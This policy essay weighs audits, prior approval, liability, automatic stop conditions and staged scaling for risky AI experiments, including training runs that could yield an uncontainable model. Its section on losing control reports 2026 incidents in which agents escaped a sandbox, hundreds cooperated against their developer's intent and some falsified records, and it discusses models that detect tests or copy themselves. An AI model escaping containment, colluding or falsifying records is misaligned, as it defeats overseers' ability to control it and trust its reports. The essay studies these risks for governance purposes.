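For auditing afterwards to suffice when harm is irreversible, the researcher or the employer must be able to bear a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. Similar experiments must also recur, because what an auditor learns from one study can only protect people in later ones.

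The limit and early discovery are essential, but a scheme can still work if one of the other two conditions is weak. If most violations are honest mistakes, lessons will help more than penalties. If every study is unique, a credible penalty can still deter cheats. The table applies the conditions to three kinds of AI experiment.

| Condition | User study | Agent test with internet access | Training run that might produce an uncontainable model |
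|---|---|---|---|
| The harm has a limit | Usually | Depends on what the agent can reach | Perhaps not |
| Someone finds it before it spreads | Usually | Often not in 2026 | Unknown |
| The developer can bear the penalty | Yes | For most break-ins | Not for the worst outcome |
| Similar experiments recur | Yes | Yes | Not after the worst outcome |

Auditing afterwards is enough for a user study in which a laboratory asks 200 adults to fill in practice tax forms and then their own, with help from two versions of a chatbot. If bad advice cost each of them $500, the laboratory would owe $100,000, which it could repay. Users can complain, and next month's study will probably be similar enough to use what an audit finds. Audits would not be enough if the chatbot talked to people who were thinking of suicide, because someone could die before an auditor read the log. The registration form would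 have to ask about such users, and if the answer is yes, a reviewer should check the study before it starts.

In 2026, developers testing AI agents often took weeks to discover break-ins that the agents had completed much faster, so audits alone were too slow. But developers run thousands of these tests, and fixing a fault found in one run can protect later ones. This favours Shavell's combination. A reviewer could approve the test environment once, a live monitor could watch the runs, and auditors could read a sample afterwards, so no one would have to approve each run. The reviewer can also limit the possible harm by restricting which sites the agent can reach, so that it can't break into a hospital, for example, as long as the restriction holds.

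The third case, a training run, fails most of the conditions if the fears about it are justified. A developer could not compensate anyone for human extinction, and no auditor would be left to learn from it. Even in a smaller catastrophe, the threat of a penalty can lose its effect. An article in Noema points out that a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to avoid doing more harm.

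### What is known about losing control

Some of the fear about such training runs is based on evidence. In the 2026 incidents, agents got out of a sandbox through flaws its maker didn't know about, hundreds of them cooperated when their developer meant to keep them apart, and some falsified records. Staff also saw a warning and let a test continue.

The rest is conjecture. In the published accounts of those incidents, no model kept running after its developer tried to stop it. Nobody has shown that a training run could produce a model that copies itself elsewhere and defeats every attempt to shut it down, or that such a model would appear without earlier warning signs from weaker ones. These claims have some basis, since they extrapolate from real failures to more capable models, but nobody can calculate the frequency of an event that has never happened. Law professor Gabriel Weil acknowledges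 in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that people who study AI safety disagree deeply about how likely a catastrophe is.

An unknown probability is a reason to doubt any particular forecast, but it doesn't make audits more suitable. If the conjecture is true, an audit after the run could come too late. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites the legal scholar Matthew Scherer's argument that losing control of AI systems would make it hard to limit their harm once they exist, but no harder to regulate their development beforehand.

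### The case against approval even here

Reviewers may not foresee the danger any better than the developer does. Weil told AXRP that the government doesn't know which steps would make an advanced system safe, and that even the leading laboratories don't really know. A committee could spend months studying the wrong risk and then approve the run. Weil would rather make the companies bear the cost of the danger, since they have most of the expertise. A company that saw a one-in-a-million risk of extinction might then choose to wait six months for better tools.

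Delaying a large run also ties up expensive computers and staff, and it postpones the model's benefits, including for safety researchers who need to study it. A less careful developer that doesn't wait for permission may overtake one that does.

Strict approval rules also give people a reason to evade them. A developer could split a large run into several that each fall below the threshold, or describe a new run as further training of an approved model. Pathogen researchers have a similar reason to answer "no" when they are unsure whether the 2026 federal policy covers their work. If the most dangerous runs escape review this way, the committee will spend its time reviewing honest developers.

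These are good objections to a committee that tries to predict what a model will do, but a reviewer can check containment without making that prediction. Biosafety committees do something similar when they match a laboratory's precautions to the microbe it handles. The reviewer can try to open an outside website from the training machines, test whether the shutdown control works, find out who can copy the model, and stage a fake break-in to see whether the alarm reaches someone with authority to stop the run.

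Checking containment also makes delay and evasion easier to manage. The reviewer can do much of the work while the team prepares the run. The computing cluster can add up all the training that went into a model, so the developer gains less by splitting a run or renaming it.

No reviewer can test for an unknown flaw like those OpenAI's agents used. A model with no internet access could also write software with a hidden weakness, which staff might install elsewhere. Approving the containment therefore makes an escape less likely and leaves fewer routes for one, but it doesn't prove that the run is safe.

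Some critics of advance rules want to punish harmful uses of AI instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that enforcement after the fact should remain the main way to police illegal conduct that AI makes possible, though it doesn't rule out preventive rules. That makes sense for fraud, where the police can look for a culprit and a court can order repayment. But if a model escapes during training, there may be no criminal user to prosecute.

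### Making developers pay for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil tries to make liability work for disasters that no company could pay for. He proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's loss. If an AI system did modest harm but could have done much more, the developer would also pay for the larger risk it had taken.

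On AXRP, Weil gives the example of a system that would kill a million people in one case out of 10,000 and wipe out humanity in one case out of a million. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths. At $10 million per life, roughly what American regulators use, that is $1 billion. But the developer pays only if a smaller accident leads to a lawsuit. If that happens one time in ten, the court must award $10 billion to make the developer bear the full risk. As Weil understands it, insurance policies tend to cover at most about that amount, so if smaller accidents were rarer, the developer would need large assets of its own to pay the larger award.

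The extinction risk adds 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive, or another $80 billion. A $10 billion insurance policy would fall far short even if a smaller accident were certain. Punitive damages can therefore address some risks that ordinary damages can't, but they are also limited by what a company can pay.

Weil concedes that his scheme can deter large disasters only if smaller, more likely incidents accompany them. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also agrees that companies might work to eliminate these warning incidents without doing much about the catastrophe. He would therefore award more damages when the measures that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the large risk. Juries would have to estimate this from the testimony of opposing experts. Weil thinks rough estimates would be good enough, as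 long as they weren't systematically too high or too low. Current American law is also an obstacle because it generally requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages and limits their size relative to the victim's loss.

Supporters of liability disagree about how much it can do alone. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil rejects the view that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. By February 2026 he was also calling for insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous abilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) announcement of a talk by him. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours limiting liability for a narrow class of catastrophic accidents and holding only the developer responsible for them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) accepts that lawsuits after the fact can't prevent every harm and need regulation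 alongside them.

An audit office could penalise near misses without waiting for an injured person to sue. But it would have to be lenient with people who reported them promptly, or they would keep quiet.

### Automatic stops and smaller steps

An automatic stop condition is a limit, set before a run starts, that halts the run when a measurement crosses it. For example, a run might stop if a training machine contacts an unknown address, or if the model's score on a hacking test exceeds a set level. People then only have to decide whether to restart the run. They don't have to decide under pressure whether the alarm matters, which is the step that went wrong at OpenAI on 27 June.

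The stop condition has to measure the right thing and trigger before the model can interfere with it. Stopping the run also can't retrieve a copy of the model that has already been moved elsewhere. If software checks a 90-day run every hour and each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, the run will stop unnecessarily about twice. Staff will then be tempted to loosen the limit, so someone outside the training team should have to approve any change.

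Staged scaling divides one large decision into several smaller ones. The developer trains a model with a fraction of the planned computing, tests it, and continues only if the results meet conditions set beforehand. This addresses Hanemann's point about waiting, because the developer learns from the smaller model instead of hoping that information will arrive by itself. Going from 1% of the planned computing to all of it takes seven doublings, so pausing two days for tests at each doubling would add two weeks.

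Scaling in stages helps only if danger grows gradually enough to show up in the tests. A dangerous ability might appear suddenly between two stages, or a model might behave well because it recognised a test. Smaller steps reduce the first problem but not the second. If someone other than the developer must approve each stage, staged scaling is a form of prior approval. Its advantage is that the reviewer sees both the plan and how a real model behaves.

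### A break-even example

Advance review pays for itself when the loss it prevents, on average, exceeds its cost. If a review costs C and prevents a share r of disasters, and an unreviewed experiment has a probability p of disaster, the loss must be larger than

C / (r × p)

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a review costs $20,000 and prevents 30% of disasters. If the risk of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the review is worth its cost when the loss would exceed about $67 million. If the risk is 1 in 100,000, that threshold rises to about $6.7 billion. The last column adds a delay that costs the developer $5 million.

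| Risk of disaster | Loss at which a $20,000 review pays | Loss at which it pays with a $5 million delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $67 million | $16.7 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $6.7 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| 1 in 10 million | $667 billion | $167 trillion |

The calculation works well for the tax chatbot. The chatbot's largest loss was $100,000, so a $20,000 review would be worth its fee only if the chance of that loss were above two-thirds. The calculation also shows that a review's fee may matter much less than the delay, so a reviewer who finishes while the team is still preparing the run is worth far more than one who makes the team wait a week.

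Weighing the cost of a review against the expected harm works badly when people can't agree on the value of what might be lost. At $10 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people would come to $80 quadrillion, so a $20,000 review would be worth its cost at any extinction risk above about 1 in 1.2 trillion. That would justify reviewing almost any experiment for which someone could imagine a route to extinction, however far-fetched, so the calculation no longer helps a reviewer choose between experiments. The $80 quadrillion figure also leaves out future generations, whose value philosophers dispute, and treats extinction as only a very large number of separate deaths.

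A different problem arises when the probability of disaster is unknown. Suppose an official gives 10% weight to experts who put the risk at 1 in 1,000 and 90% weight to those who put it at 1 in 10 million. The average is about 1 in 10,000, almost all of it from the first group's estimate, and review is worth its cost if a disaster would cause at least about $667 million in losses. If the official gives the first group only 1% weight, that threshold rises to about $6.6 billion. Nobody has data that could show which weight is right. The assumption that review prevents 30% of disasters is equally uncertain, because nobody has compared similar AI experiments with and without review.

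An average is also a poor guide when one disaster would rule out any further attempts. An insurer that loses money on one ship can earn it back on the next hundred. But if developers carried out 1,000 training runs, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unrecoverable disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%, and the gains from the other runs could not make up for it. It is more sensible to require a level of containment for such runs that reviewers can test, and to use the break-even formula only to choose between ways of reaching that level.
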